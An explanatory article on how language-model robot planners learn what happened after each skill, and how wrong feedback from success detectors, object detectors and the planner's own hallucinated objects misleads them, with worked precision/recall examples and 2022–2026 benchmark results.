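# Wrong perception feedback in robots planned by language models

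## How does a language-model robot planner find out what happened?

In a robot planned by a language model, a program trained mainly on text acts as the planner, which decides what the robot does next, while other software moves the arm and wheels. Someone gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the can in the top drawer". The planner then outputs a skill, which is a short action the robot can execute on command, such as "pick up the can" or "open the top drawer". In recent systems, the planner is often a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and outputs text.

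Language models suit robot planning because their training text contains a lot about how everyday tasks divide into steps. But the planner needs a feedback source to learn whether the gripper has just closed on a particular can or two centimetres to the left of it. A feedback source is anything that informs the planner about the world: a detector, a force sensor, a person, or the model's own reading of a camera image. All of these are sometimes wrong. When one is, the planner often continues with steps that would be sensible if the feedback were correct.

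### From instruction to next step

The planner reads the instruction, a list of available skills and a record of the task so far, then picks one skill. A controller executes it. A feedback source describes the result in words, the description is added to the record, and the planner reads the updated record to pick again. The loop ends when the planner picks "done" or time runs out.

Suppose the robot stands at a kitchen counter with an apple and a can on it. The planner reads `Scene: apple, can` and picks "pick up the can". The arm moves, and the planner reads `Success: yes`. It then picks "go to the drawer", "open the top drawer", "put the can in the drawer" and "close the top drawer", one at a time. If each step is reported as a success, it picks "done". The planner bases every choice on a few words of text, which are all the information it has about the can.

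Turning a physical result into text feedback for the planner is difficult. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, ties the completion of a task to its physical effects, such as changes in objects and contact, and notes that a closed gripper does not by itself confirm a secure grasp. A motor controller can correctly report that the fingers reached their commanded position even when there is nothing between them. In the survey's example of a missed grasp, the position estimate could be out of date, the grasp could be unsuitable, or the arm could have moved too late. Even a correct `Success: no` therefore omits much of what the planner would need to choose a better next step.

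Published evidence that feedback changes what a robot does is limited. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 papers on language in embodied agents, meaning robots and simulated agents that act in an environment. Only 30 of them reported an observed outcome leading to a revision that changed a later decision or attempt. The count covers what papers report about the role of language, so it does not measure how many robots use feedback this way.

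### Inner Monologue

*Inner Monologue* (2022), by Wenlong Huang and colleagues at Google, is an early and clear version of the feedback loop. Its planner was a language model that received no images. All its information about the scene came as text in its prompt, in snippets as short as `success: no` and `scene: coke can, apple`, so the prompt became a mix of steps and reports.

Huang and colleagues used three kinds of feedback. Success feedback was a yes or no on whether the last skill had achieved its intended effect, and it came from a success detector (in this case a pair of learned models). Object feedback was a list of the things in view, supplied by an object detector, a program that finds and names objects in an image. For human feedback, a person could answer the planner's questions about the scene or change the request partway through the task.

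On a real tabletop, the robot completed 90% of its trials with both object and success feedback. With only one of the two, it completed 45% or 40%, depending on which. The gap may be this large because the two sources provide different information. A report that a stacking step failed doesn't list what is now on the table, and a list of blocks doesn't show whether the last one landed where it should.

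*Inner Monologue* compares its planner in a real kitchen with SayCan, an earlier Google planner. SayCan picks skills by combining their relevance to the instruction with an estimate of their value in the current state, but it receives no text report on how a skill turned out. The *Inner Monologue* planner, which does receive such feedback, succeeded in 60.4% of trials, compared with 30.8% for SayCan.

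Huang and colleagues reported that the robot made extra attempts at a finished step when the success detector wrongly reported a failure. When the detector wrongly reported a success, the planner's text lacked part of the true state and contained no reason to retry. The planner also sometimes ignored its feedback. Overall, feedback removed some failures and introduced new kinds. The success rates above combine both effects, so they do not show how many of the remaining failures began with a wrong report.

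### Four ways a report can be wrong

A report can record a failed step as a success or a successful step as a failure. It can also list an object that isn't in the scene or omit one that is.

| | In the report, but not in the world | In the world, but not in the report |
|---|---|---|
| **Success of a step** | **False success:** a report that a step succeeded when it failed | **False failure:** a report that a step failed when it succeeded |
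| **Presence of an object** | **Phantom object:** an object in the report, or in the planner's assumptions, that is not in the scene | **Missed object:** an object in the scene that is absent from the report |

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) uses "false success" in the same sense. In its simulated episodes, the robot reports success based only on readings from its own body, while the simulator's record of the object's position shows that the robot failed.

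A constructed episode with the can and the drawer illustrates the differences. The planner gets a report after every skill on whether it succeeded, and a list of objects whenever the robot arrives somewhere new. Each row is a separate run with one wrong report.

| Error | What is true | What the planner reads | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | The gripper closed beside the can, which still stands on the counter | `Pick up the can. Success: yes` | Go to the drawer |
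| False failure | The gripper is holding the can | `Pick up the can. Success: no` | Pick up the can |
| Phantom object | On the counter are an apple and a red mug, and no can | `Scene: apple, can` | Pick up the can |
| Missed object | The can stands behind a cereal box | `Scene: apple, cereal box` | Go to the table and look there |

A real planner might choose differently, but each choice in the last column is a reasonable response to the text beside it.

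A false success takes the longest to discover. If the detector wrongly reports that the robot has picked up a can, the robot crosses the kitchen, opens the drawer and tries to put the can away with an empty hand. If the detector then correctly returns `Success: no` for "put the can in the drawer", the planner can still recover, but the obvious response is to retry the placing, although the step that failed was the pick-up. If the detector wrongly reports success again, the planner closes the drawer and picks "done" while the can is still on the counter.

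After a false report of a failed grasp, the gripper has to open before it can grasp again, which releases the can. The can may drop an inch and delay the robot by a few seconds, or it may roll off the counter, undoing a grasp that had worked.

With the phantom can on its list, the robot reaches towards the mug or empty space. A correct `Success: no` does little good here, because the can stays on the list and another attempt still looks worthwhile. The missed can doesn't cause any skill to fail. The robot drives to the table, detects no can there, and may end up telling its user that the kitchen has none. Every success verdict along the way can be right, so none of them exposes the mistake.

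### Precision and recall

Two fractions describe how often a success detector makes each kind of error:

- **Precision** = correct reports of success ÷ all reports of success. False successes lower it.
- **Recall** = correct reports of success ÷ all steps that really succeeded. False failures lower it.

Suppose a robot attempts 100 steps, of which 70 succeed and 30 fail, and its success detector reports success for 63 of the 70 and, wrongly, for 9 of the 30. Its precision is the share of its 72 success reports that are correct, 63 out of 72 or 87.5%. Its recall is the share of the 70 successful steps that it reports as successes, 63 out of 70 or 90%. For an object detector, precision is the share of listed objects that are really there, and recall is the share of objects really there that it lists.

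Precision depends on the robot as well as on the detector. On a clumsier robot that succeeds in only 30 of 100 steps, the same detector, with the same error rates, reports success for 27 of the 30 successes and 21 of the 70 failures. Only 27 of its 48 success reports are then correct, a precision of about 56%. Precision measured on a robot that rarely fails is therefore a poor guide to the detector's precision on one that often fails.

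The meanings of "positive" and "negative" differ between papers. In *Inner Monologue*, a false positive is a false success. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the same way, for a command wrongly judged complete. Papers on failure detection often reverse the labels because they aim to detect failures, so a false positive is a false failure, or false alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) both count a run as positive when the robot fails. In *SAFE* (2025), a successful run becomes a false positive once its failure score crosses the alarm threshold.

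Precision and recall depend on whether failure or success is treated as the positive class. With failure as the positive, the detector in the first example catches 21 of 30 failures, a recall of 70%, and 21 of its 28 alarms are correct, a precision of 75%. With success as the positive, its recall on the same 100 steps is 90%, so two papers could report different recalls for the same detector and data.

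### Planners that see the images themselves

Since 2022, language-model planners have become able to take images as input, and many systems no longer rely on a separate detector to describe the scene. The wheeled humanoid in *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stays close to the older loop. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, turns a request into a sequence of skills and then judges from the head camera's images whether each skill is complete. Because the same model now plans and detects success, a misread image directly affects the next decision, and there is no separate report to check it against.

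*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google robot planner that uses continuous video to track its progress through a task and decide when to move on to the next step. When sorting video frames into five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly finished, the model chose the right band 57.4% of the time, better than the other models in the comparison. This figure doesn't measure how often the model declares an unfinished task finished, because milder mistakes, such as choosing a neighbouring band, also count as errors. But it shows that a model can process video of a whole task and still misjudge how far along the task is.

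Planners now also tend to call skills as tools, which are functions that the model invokes by name and whose results are added to its context. *FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose tools include "navigate", "pick" and "place", but also "ask_human", "done" and "observe", which lets the planner choose to take another look. After a skill runs, the system returns the robot's state, new images and, for skills it assesses visually, a verdict from a second model. The verdict can be success, failure or uncertain, whereas the 2022 detector could return only yes or no.

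Agarwal and colleagues ran 50 trials on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. It completed 35 tasks, and 17 of those successes depended on the planner learning that a tool call or a check had failed and then recovering. The planner had no test for whether the whole task was complete, so it had to call "done" on its own judgement.

General coding agents can also act as the planner. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) connected Claude Code and Codex to robots through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, and withheld the official score, so each agent had to decide when it had finished. It also varied how much the agent did between reports. The agent either issued one action per reply or wrote a short program that ran several actions and could check the scene along the way. Across 13 such interfaces, which also differed in the kind of action available,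 Claude Code's success rate in simulation ranged from 45% to 81%.

The same benchmark keeps the simulated world running for eight seconds while the model writes each reply, so a report that was accurate when the camera took the picture can be wrong by the time the robot acts on it.

In two-level systems, a report can also determine when the robot stops moving. Hu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied robots in which a planner issues a command in words and an action model turns the command and images directly into motion. The robot keeps moving until a stopping rule applies. A success detector was a consistently good stopping rule, though it used the simulator's internal state, which no real robot can access. The planner's forecast of how long a command would take was the worst rule tested. If a detector wrongly reports success, the robot stops too early, and if it wrongly reports failure,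 the arm keeps working after what the command asked for is done.

Text can help even planners that receive the camera image. Hu and colleagues found that such planners did better with added text if it was based on the positions of objects or on which objects were touching. The positions came from the same image, so in principle the text added nothing new. They tentatively suggest that vision-language models tend to ignore their image input as tasks get harder.

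## How often are success detectors wrong?

In tests published in October 2026, the best success detector reached a balanced accuracy of about 95% on a robot that appeared in its training data. On recordings from other laboratories, no detector reached 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes that a detector recognises and the share of failures that it recognises. Guessing or giving the same answer every time scores 50%.

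A planner's designer needs the two shares separately, but many papers publish only the average, or plain accuracy, which can be more misleading still.

### Hand-written rules

The simplest success detector is a geometric rule. It measures a few quantities, such as the positions of a can and a drawer, compares them with thresholds, and reports success once all the thresholds are met. On a real robot the positions usually come from cameras, so even a sensible rule can return the wrong result if a cereal box hides the can or the position estimate is off by two centimetres.

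A rule can also be wrong even when the positions are exact, as they are in a simulator. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the rules for 142 simulated tasks from three benchmarks. A language-model agent looked for situations that a rule would misjudge and built them in the simulator. A separate model then checked pictures of these situations, and two human annotators confirmed every defect that remained. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects produced false successes and 21 produced false failures.

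One rule for placing an object on a stand checked that the object was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and that the robot had commanded its grippers to open. It reported success while a gripper still held the object 21 cm above the stand. In 16 of the defects, the rule relied on an indirect signal, such as a command instead of the actual state of the fingers. In 17 cases the rule omitted something the instruction required, and in 15 it added a requirement the instruction did not mention. Most of the rest came from loose thresholds, but three rules checked the result too early, in one case when a stack of blocks was already toppling.

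Song and colleagues then repaired the rules and re-scored recordings of existing robot controllers. On the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, the repaired rules rejected between 3.3% and 10.2% of each controller's reported successes. On RoboDojo, they rejected none but accepted up to 13.0% of the reported failures. The repairs cover only the defects the audit found, so the true error rates may be higher.

Rule-based success detectors on a real robot can use only what the robot senses. Bai and colleagues built checks from the robot's own readings and camera measurements, and these agreed with 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels. Agreement was 97.3% for grasps but only 80.0% for placements, probably because the gripper's readings help confirm a grasp but don't show where a released object came to rest. The figures don't show how many of the disagreements were false successes.

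### Trained classifiers and vision-language models

A trained classifier takes images from before and after a skill and outputs "success" or "failure". It learns from labelled examples which differences matter, so nobody has to write thresholds. But it also learns the camera angle, lighting and objects of those examples, and may fail when they change.

A vision-language model receives images and a question, such as "Did the robot put the can in the drawer?", and answers in text or with a probability. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du and colleagues trained an early model of this kind, Flamingo, to answer such questions. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports the results. When a real robot inserting gears was filmed from a new angle, Flamingo kept a balanced accuracy of about 90%, while a purpose-built detector fell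 to between 51% and 78%. On unfamiliar first-person videos filmed by people, Flamingo scored only 62%.

AHA (2024) is a vision-language model trained on failures that its developers created by disturbing successful simulated runs. It outperformed GPT-4o on most measures in its developers' tests. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) report 64% accuracy for AHA and 80% for GPT-4o on RoboFail, a set of real-robot recordings. They measured GPT-4o's accuracy themselves but took AHA's from its original paper, so the two tests may have differed in detail.

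Guardian, the detector that Pacaud and colleagues built, takes images from before and after a step, writes out its reasoning and then classifies the step as a success or failure. They also trained a much smaller classifier on the same data, using image features from the model CLIP. On three real-world test sets, Guardian was right 86%, 77% and 85% of the time, compared with 42%, 51% and 52% for the smaller classifier.

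### Blocked views, small displacements and contact

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors, all built on vision-language models, on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Of these attempts, 1,176 were failures and 1,021 were successes. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%.

The results depended more on what a viewer had to see to judge success than on the robot or the type of task. Detectors did well when they only had to notice which object had moved. Their accuracy was close to chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated in its hole. On a set of assembly tasks with small parts, no detector exceeded 60%.

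A blocked or misleading view can make a failure look like a success. In one failed grasp from the benchmark, the gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes appeared to be between its fingers, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The detector had all three views and output "success". In a simulated experiment by Guan and colleagues, which Li and colleagues describe, some attempts failed because the object hovered over a tray instead of resting in it. A vision-language model classified 148 of the 160 failures in which the object hung below the tray's rim as successes.

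Small displacements are hard to detect because the detail that decides the outcome may cover only a few dozen pixels. Guardian detected 96% of failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the robot moved the right object and left it in the wrong place or state. Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether a closer view would help. A model first selected the part of the image needed to judge the outcome, and Gemini 3 Flash then judged the cropped recording. Its average score rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, so the size of the detail explains only some of the errors.

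Detectors also make mistakes about what the images clearly show. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple while carrying it to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but the detector's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. Pacaud and colleagues had a person check 300 of Guardian's reasoning traces. Depending on the test set, 68% to 93% of the errors began with a wrong description of the images, and the rest came from faulty reasoning about a correct description.

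Some recordings don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, had one person label 200 public robot videos, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. A hand may hide the object, the video may stop too soon, or a brief slip may fall between the sampled frames. A detector that can only output yes or no will still output one of them for such a video.

### Error rates in both directions

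Few evaluations give separate rates for successes and failures, but *OSCAR* (2026) does. It presents a model that generates videos of robot actions, and it uses GPT-5 to judge the videos. As a check, GPT-5 also judged 100 real-robot clips that people had labelled. Li and colleagues report separate rates for a detector that judges the scene after each manipulation in a system called Thea. The table also includes Guardian and RoboFAC-7B, a detector from *FailBench* trained specifically on robot failures.

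| Detector | Test set | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian (Pacaud and colleagues) | Two large sets of constructed failures and two smaller real-robot sets, mostly balanced | 91% | 76% |
| GPT-5 (*OSCAR*) | 50 successes and 50 failures, real robots | 66% | 90% |
| Thea's detector (Li and colleagues) | 90 checkpoints | 100% | 93% of failed and 87% of unfinished steps |
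| RoboFAC-7B (Navasardyan and colleagues) | 30 successes and 30 failures, real robots | 7% | 100% |

Li and colleagues conclude that, in the studies that report which way learned detectors err, the detectors tend to accept failures as successes. In their clearest case, a detector used with RoboTwin 2.0 accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. Navasardyan and colleagues noticed the same tendency when they read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the best open model in their test. Its reasoning often identified an uncertain detail, but the model still answered "success". They read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed procedure.

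But the tendency isn't universal. GPT-5 missed a third of the real successes and accepted only 5 of 50 failures, and RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" almost every time. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and on how the question is worded. In one test that Li and colleagues describe, a vision-language model wrongly accepted 26.1% of failed attempts to pick up and place a can. After researchers tuned the wording of its instruction, it accepted none of the failures in the same clips, but it recognised only 68.8% of the successes. Even paraphrasing the task description switched GPT-5.1's rating between failure and success on 15.3% of 613 robot recordings.

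The newest rates come from Chen, who trained the detector RoboJev on about 52,600 robot episodes. The first test set had 268 recordings (111 successes, 157 failures) of the SO-101, a low-cost arm. RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 95.2%, and the general models GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 92% and 93%. On the second test set, 459 recordings (263 successes, 196 failures) from laboratories and robots outside RoboJev's training data, RoboJev scored 78.2% and the general models between 74% and 79%. The comparison is uneven because RoboJev received at least ten images per attempt and the general models only four.

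Unfamiliar robots can't fully explain the drop. It was about as large for the general models as for RoboJev, even though Chen had not trained the general models on SO-101 recordings. The second set may contain harder cases or poorer camera views.

It is also hard to say how much detectors improved during 2026. In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% on recordings of SO-101 attempts. GPT-6 Astra later scored 93% in Chen's test, which used recordings from the same collection. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. But *FailBench* used only attempts by the most successful of seven robot controllers, while Chen used attempts by all seven, and weaker controllers may fail in more obvious ways.

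All five purpose-built detectors in *FailBench* scored below the general models they were trained from, though Guardian's gap was tiny. Guardian did better than its starting model on the two sources its developers had created, but worse on average over the other eleven (59.6% against 63.9%). RoboJev also scored slightly lower than its starting model on the recordings from other laboratories.

### What overall accuracy hides

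Plain accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, so it depends on how many of the test recordings are failures. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on 960 failures and 244 successes. A detector that always answers "failure" would score 79.7% on that set. Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC-7B on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, and it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures. A planner relying on it would repeat almost every step it had completed.

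The test set for ViFailback, another detector, has 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failure" would be 89.0% accurate. A general model's published accuracy of 90.0% on that set is therefore weak evidence that it can tell failures from successes. Pacaud and colleagues also report only accuracy in their main comparison, so AHA's 64% there could mean that it missed many failures or that it rejected many successes.

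Balanced accuracy removes the effect of class balance but still combines the two kinds of error. GPT-5's rates of 66% and 90% average to 78%, and a detector with those rates swapped would get the same score. RoboJev also scored 78% on unfamiliar recordings. Chen doesn't give separate rates for successes and failures on those recordings, but found that RoboJev's estimated probability of success was often too low. This suggests false failures, but doesn't show how many there were.

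### False successes that the robot's own readings miss

Many robots judge success from proprioception (readings of their own joints and grippers), without a camera. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* measured how well a second check, using either more proprioception or an image, could find failures that this method had counted as successes.

The study simulated a two-armed robot transferring a cube and inserting a peg into a socket. A fixed program moved the arms. Before each attempt, the simulator slightly shifted and turned the object and changed its friction, so some attempts failed for physical reasons. The study kept only attempts that a simple proprioceptive check marked as successful, 500 per task. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions had actually failed.

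The first check therefore had a precision of 52% on the cube and 68% on the peg. Those figures depend on the disturbances used in the study and are weak evidence about robots in normal use. The study discarded every attempt that the check marked as a failure, so it can't show how often the check marked a success as a failure.

The study then trained two classifiers to separate the real successes from the false ones. The proprioceptive classifier used 39 statistics of how fast the arm joints moved. The visual classifier used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and apparent size in the final image. The results are for 150 attempts per task held back from training.

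| Task | Second check | False successes caught | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Proprioception | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Cube transfer | Vision | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Peg insertion | Proprioception | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Peg insertion | Vision | 93.8% | 99.0% |

Either proprioception or vision alone was enough for the cube. For the peg, proprioception missed about a third of the false successes and rejected almost a fifth of the real ones, while vision did well on both.

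Even the proprioceptive results are probably too optimistic. In the first 100 time steps of the cube task, the velocity measure averaged 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The difference is about one standard deviation, but only because simulated runs vary so little and the study added no sensor noise. On a real robot, noise in the joint sensors would probably hide a difference of one part in a thousand. The gap was larger in the next 100 steps (0.2002 against 0.1929), so some of it might still be detectable, but confirming that would take a test with realistic noise.

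The tasks also favoured proprioception. A failed cube transfer changes the weight on an arm, which affects its motion, so these failures were not really silent. In the peg task, the program steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path reflected how far the peg had shifted, which might not happen with a learned controller.

The visual classifier's task was also easy, since it found the object by its colour in a clean computer-generated image. A real kitchen has clutter, shadows and other objects of the same colour. The study is good evidence that joint readings can miss a badly seated peg, but we can't infer from its 94% how often a real camera would detect one.

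### How many reports are wrong?

The share of "success" reports that are wrong is 100% minus the precision, so it depends on both the detector and how often the skill works. The same is true of "failure" reports.

Suppose a skill succeeds 90% of the time, and its detector recognises 95% of successes and 80% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 succeed and 100 fail:

- The detector reports success for 855 of the real successes and 20 of the failures. Of its 875 success reports, 20 are wrong, or 2.3%.
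- It reports failure for 80 of the real failures and 45 of the successes. Of its 125 failure reports, 45 are wrong, or 36%.

The detector's reports of failure are far less likely to be correct than its reports of success, even though it recognises successes better than failures. This is because successes are nine times as common, so misjudging even 5% of them produces many false reports of failure.

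If the skill succeeds only half the time, the same detector reports success for 475 of 500 successes and 100 of 500 failures. 17% of its success reports are wrong (100 of 575), but only 6% of its failure reports (25 of 425).

The same sums work for the measured rates of Guardian and GPT-5, on the optimistic assumption that those rates would hold on another robot.

| Detector | Skill succeeds | Wrong "success" reports | Wrong "failure" reports |
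|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 90% | 2.3% | 36% |
| Constructed example | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| Guardian | 90% | 2.8% | 52% |
| Guardian | 50% | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 1.7% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 13% | 27% |

When a skill is reliable, more than half of the failure reports from either detector would be false, so a planner that retried after each one would mostly repeat steps that had worked.

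The opposite problem appears when a robot rarely succeeds and its detector is lenient. In SEAR, a benchmark of 330 simulated robot tasks that Li and colleagues describe, one coding agent had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong.

Errors also become more likely over a long task. In the constructed example with the 90% skill, the chance of a false success at any one step is 10% × 20%, or 2%, and the chance of a false failure is 90% × 5%, or 4.5%. Over ten independent steps, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, about 18%, and the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.955¹⁰, about 37%.

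In practice, steps are seldom independent. A cupboard door that blocks the camera may block it for several steps in a row, so the errors at those steps are correlated. For the same error rate per step, fewer tasks would then contain an error, but the tasks with errors would tend to have several. Checking again from the same camera would also help less than you would expect from the single-step figures.

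## What happens when a detector or a person describes the scene wrongly?

Suppose someone asks a robot to put the cans on a counter into the recycling bin. If the object detector mistakes a red mug for a can, the robot may throw the mug away. If the detector misses a can hidden behind a cereal box, the planner picks "done" too early.

The planner can also invent an object that no source reported. Suppose the detector's list is correct and the room has no recycling bin. If the planner still outputs "put the can in the recycling bin", it has made up the bin, most likely because the instruction mentions one. The robot may then search the room for it or drop the can into something else. A better detector would reduce errors in the report, but it can't prevent this one because the report was already correct. The planner in *Inner Monologue* sometimes proposed skills for objects that weren't in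 the scene, despite the feedback it had received.

### Object detectors in 2022 and 2026

In the kitchen experiments of *Inner Monologue*, a person listed the visible objects, because the aim was to measure how much accurate object feedback helps. The 60.4% success rate in these experiments therefore doesn't show how the robot would cope with a detector's mistakes. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues ran two detectors, ViLD and MDETR, on ten kitchen episodes. Both look for objects by name, and neither was trained further on images of the kitchen.

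In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues tested how well several systems find the objects a request refers to, a task called grounding. They used recorded scans of four scenes and 103 requests with 148 target objects in total. Some requests were simple ("black chair"), while others required some reasoning ("somewhere to put my organic waste").

| System | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLD | 2022, ten kitchen episodes | 85.7% | 72.0% |
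| MDETR | 2022, ten kitchen episodes | 39.6% | 87.5% |
| Object map built in advance | 2026, 103 requests | 26.1% | 71.1% |
| Object map plus a vision-language model that checks candidates | 2026, 103 requests | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| FEIJOA's grounding agent | 2026, 103 requests | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 2026, 103 requests | 100% | 97.3% |

With eight objects in view, MDETR's rates would give a list of about 18 names, seven of them correct and almost 11 for objects that aren't there. ViLD's rates would give about seven names, including one for an object that isn't there, and would miss two of the eight real objects.

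Low precision wastes the robot's time and can lead it to act on the wrong thing. If someone asks for a can and there is none, a list like MDETR's may well include one, and the robot will try to pick it up. If someone asks for an empty counter, the list may never become empty. But a falsely listed object that has nothing to do with the task is harmless. Low recall makes plans too short. At ViLD's rate, the requested can would be missing from the planner's list in more than a quarter of the cases where it is in plain sight, and the planner would stop clearing the counter too soon.

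Huang and colleagues also report accuracy, which was 88.9% for ViLD and 68.2% for MDETR. Accuracy is as misleading here as it is for success detectors. The figures together imply that only about a quarter of the possible objects were in view, so a detector that never listed anything would be about 75% accurate.

Even a perfect detector can't detect objects hidden from the camera. In one tabletop task, the robot had to finish a stack of three blocks, but at the start the upper of two stacked blocks hid the lower one. When the robot ran its detector only once, before the first step, it completed 20% of its tabletop trials, and it often failed because the plan left out hidden objects. When it updated its list of detected objects after each step, it completed 45%.

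In the 2026 test, a detector with a fixed vocabulary goes through the scan before anyone makes a request, and the object map stores a numerical description of each object. A request then returns every object whose description is similar enough, so precision is low. The map found about 105 of the 148 targets, along with some 300 wrong objects. Many of these may be real objects that don't fit the request, unlike the phantoms in the 2022 test, but a robot sent to the wrong chair still fails. When a vision-language model checked the candidates, precision rose to 74.7%. Recall hardly changed, because this check can't add objects that the map lacks.

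FEIJOA's agent searches the scan only after it receives a request. It inspects the candidates and rewrites its query if they don't fit. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model the agent runs on, did as well or better on precision and recall when it received every frame of the scan at once, and it took 17 seconds per request instead of 30. Most of the agent's advantage over the map may therefore come from the model and not from the search procedure. But the agent did better on requests for sets of objects, such as "plush toys", where it got 93% exactly right, compared with 85% for the model alone.

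In FEIJOA's 50 robot trials, grounding picked the wrong object only once. But the system assumes that nothing in the room moves unless the robot moves it. If a person takes a cup to another table after the scan, the system will still place the cup at its old location and miss it at the new one. Agarwal and colleagues also give no separate result for requests whose target isn't in the room.

### Objects that the planner invents

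*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models do when a task doesn't match the scene. Each model received a task description and a list of objects with their possible states, all as text. It had to turn the task into formal goals, such as "the soap is inside the washing machine". The researchers counted any object in the goals that wasn't on the list as a hallucination.

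The prompts came from VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, two simulated household environments. The researchers changed them in four ways:

- **Distractor injection** adds up to three absent household objects to the task description.
- **Object removal** deletes something the task needs from the list.
- **Synonym substitution** renames objects on the list, so that "washing machine" becomes "washer".
- **Scene–task contradiction** replaces the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene.

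This produced 2,574 altered prompts. The table gives the VirtualHome results for all 12 models, one of which ran both with and without reasoning. Each figure shows what share of the objects mentioned in the goals were not on the list.

| Model | Original | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 19.7% | 48.6% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 57.1% |
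| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 16.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 3.6% | 26.4% | 36.6% | 13.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | 5.6% | 28.2% | 33.4% | 14.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6% | 6.3% | 21.1% | 14.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
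| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral Large | 1.6% | 14.0% | 21.1% | 15.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |

Contradictory scenes produced the highest error rate for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made more errors with synonyms. Most rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, where the task descriptions spell out the steps and leave less to infer. Contradictions still produced error rates as high as 73.1% there, for Gemma 2, although Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors.

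A second measure is the share of missing objects that still appeared in the goals. For contradictory scenes in VirtualHome, this share ranged from 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71% for Qwen, with GPT-4o at 61%.

Some of these hallucinations would do little harm. In one example, the altered task is to put books on a shelf without bumping into a printer that isn't there. The model added the goal of not touching the printer, which counts as a hallucination, but a robot can't fail at it. In synonym errors, the object exists and the model only used its old name, though that could still stop a robot whose software looks objects up by exact name.

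A plan without hallucinations can still be wrong. When a task called for a washing machine and the list of objects had none, one model's plan was to turn on the shower. Another model wrote that there was no cat to pick up and planned to pick up some clothes instead. Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often five of the larger models refused or returned an empty plan when they did not hallucinate. The rate ranged from 17% to 74% in contradictory scenes and from 3% to 20% after a single object was removed.

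Reasoning seems to help a model find objects that are in the scene, but it can also let the model justify including an object that is absent. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at ignoring distractors and using the new names, but doubled its hallucination rate in contradictory scenes. The reasoning of the two distilled DeepSeek models suggests why, since they often noticed that the washing machine wasn't listed and then concluded that the task implied one. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, reasoning raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's recall from 53% to 95%.

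In VirtualHome, the researchers tried two ways of correcting the goals afterwards on three of the smaller models. They either told the model only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene or named the objects that weren't there.

| Measure | Before | After a general warning | After naming the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mentioned objects not on the list, distractor | 26–27% | 9–12% | 2–4% |
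| Share of mentioned objects not on the list, contradiction | 39–53% | 19–39% | 17–38% |
| Share of missing objects that appeared in the goals, contradiction | 66–71% | 55–61% | 25–42% |

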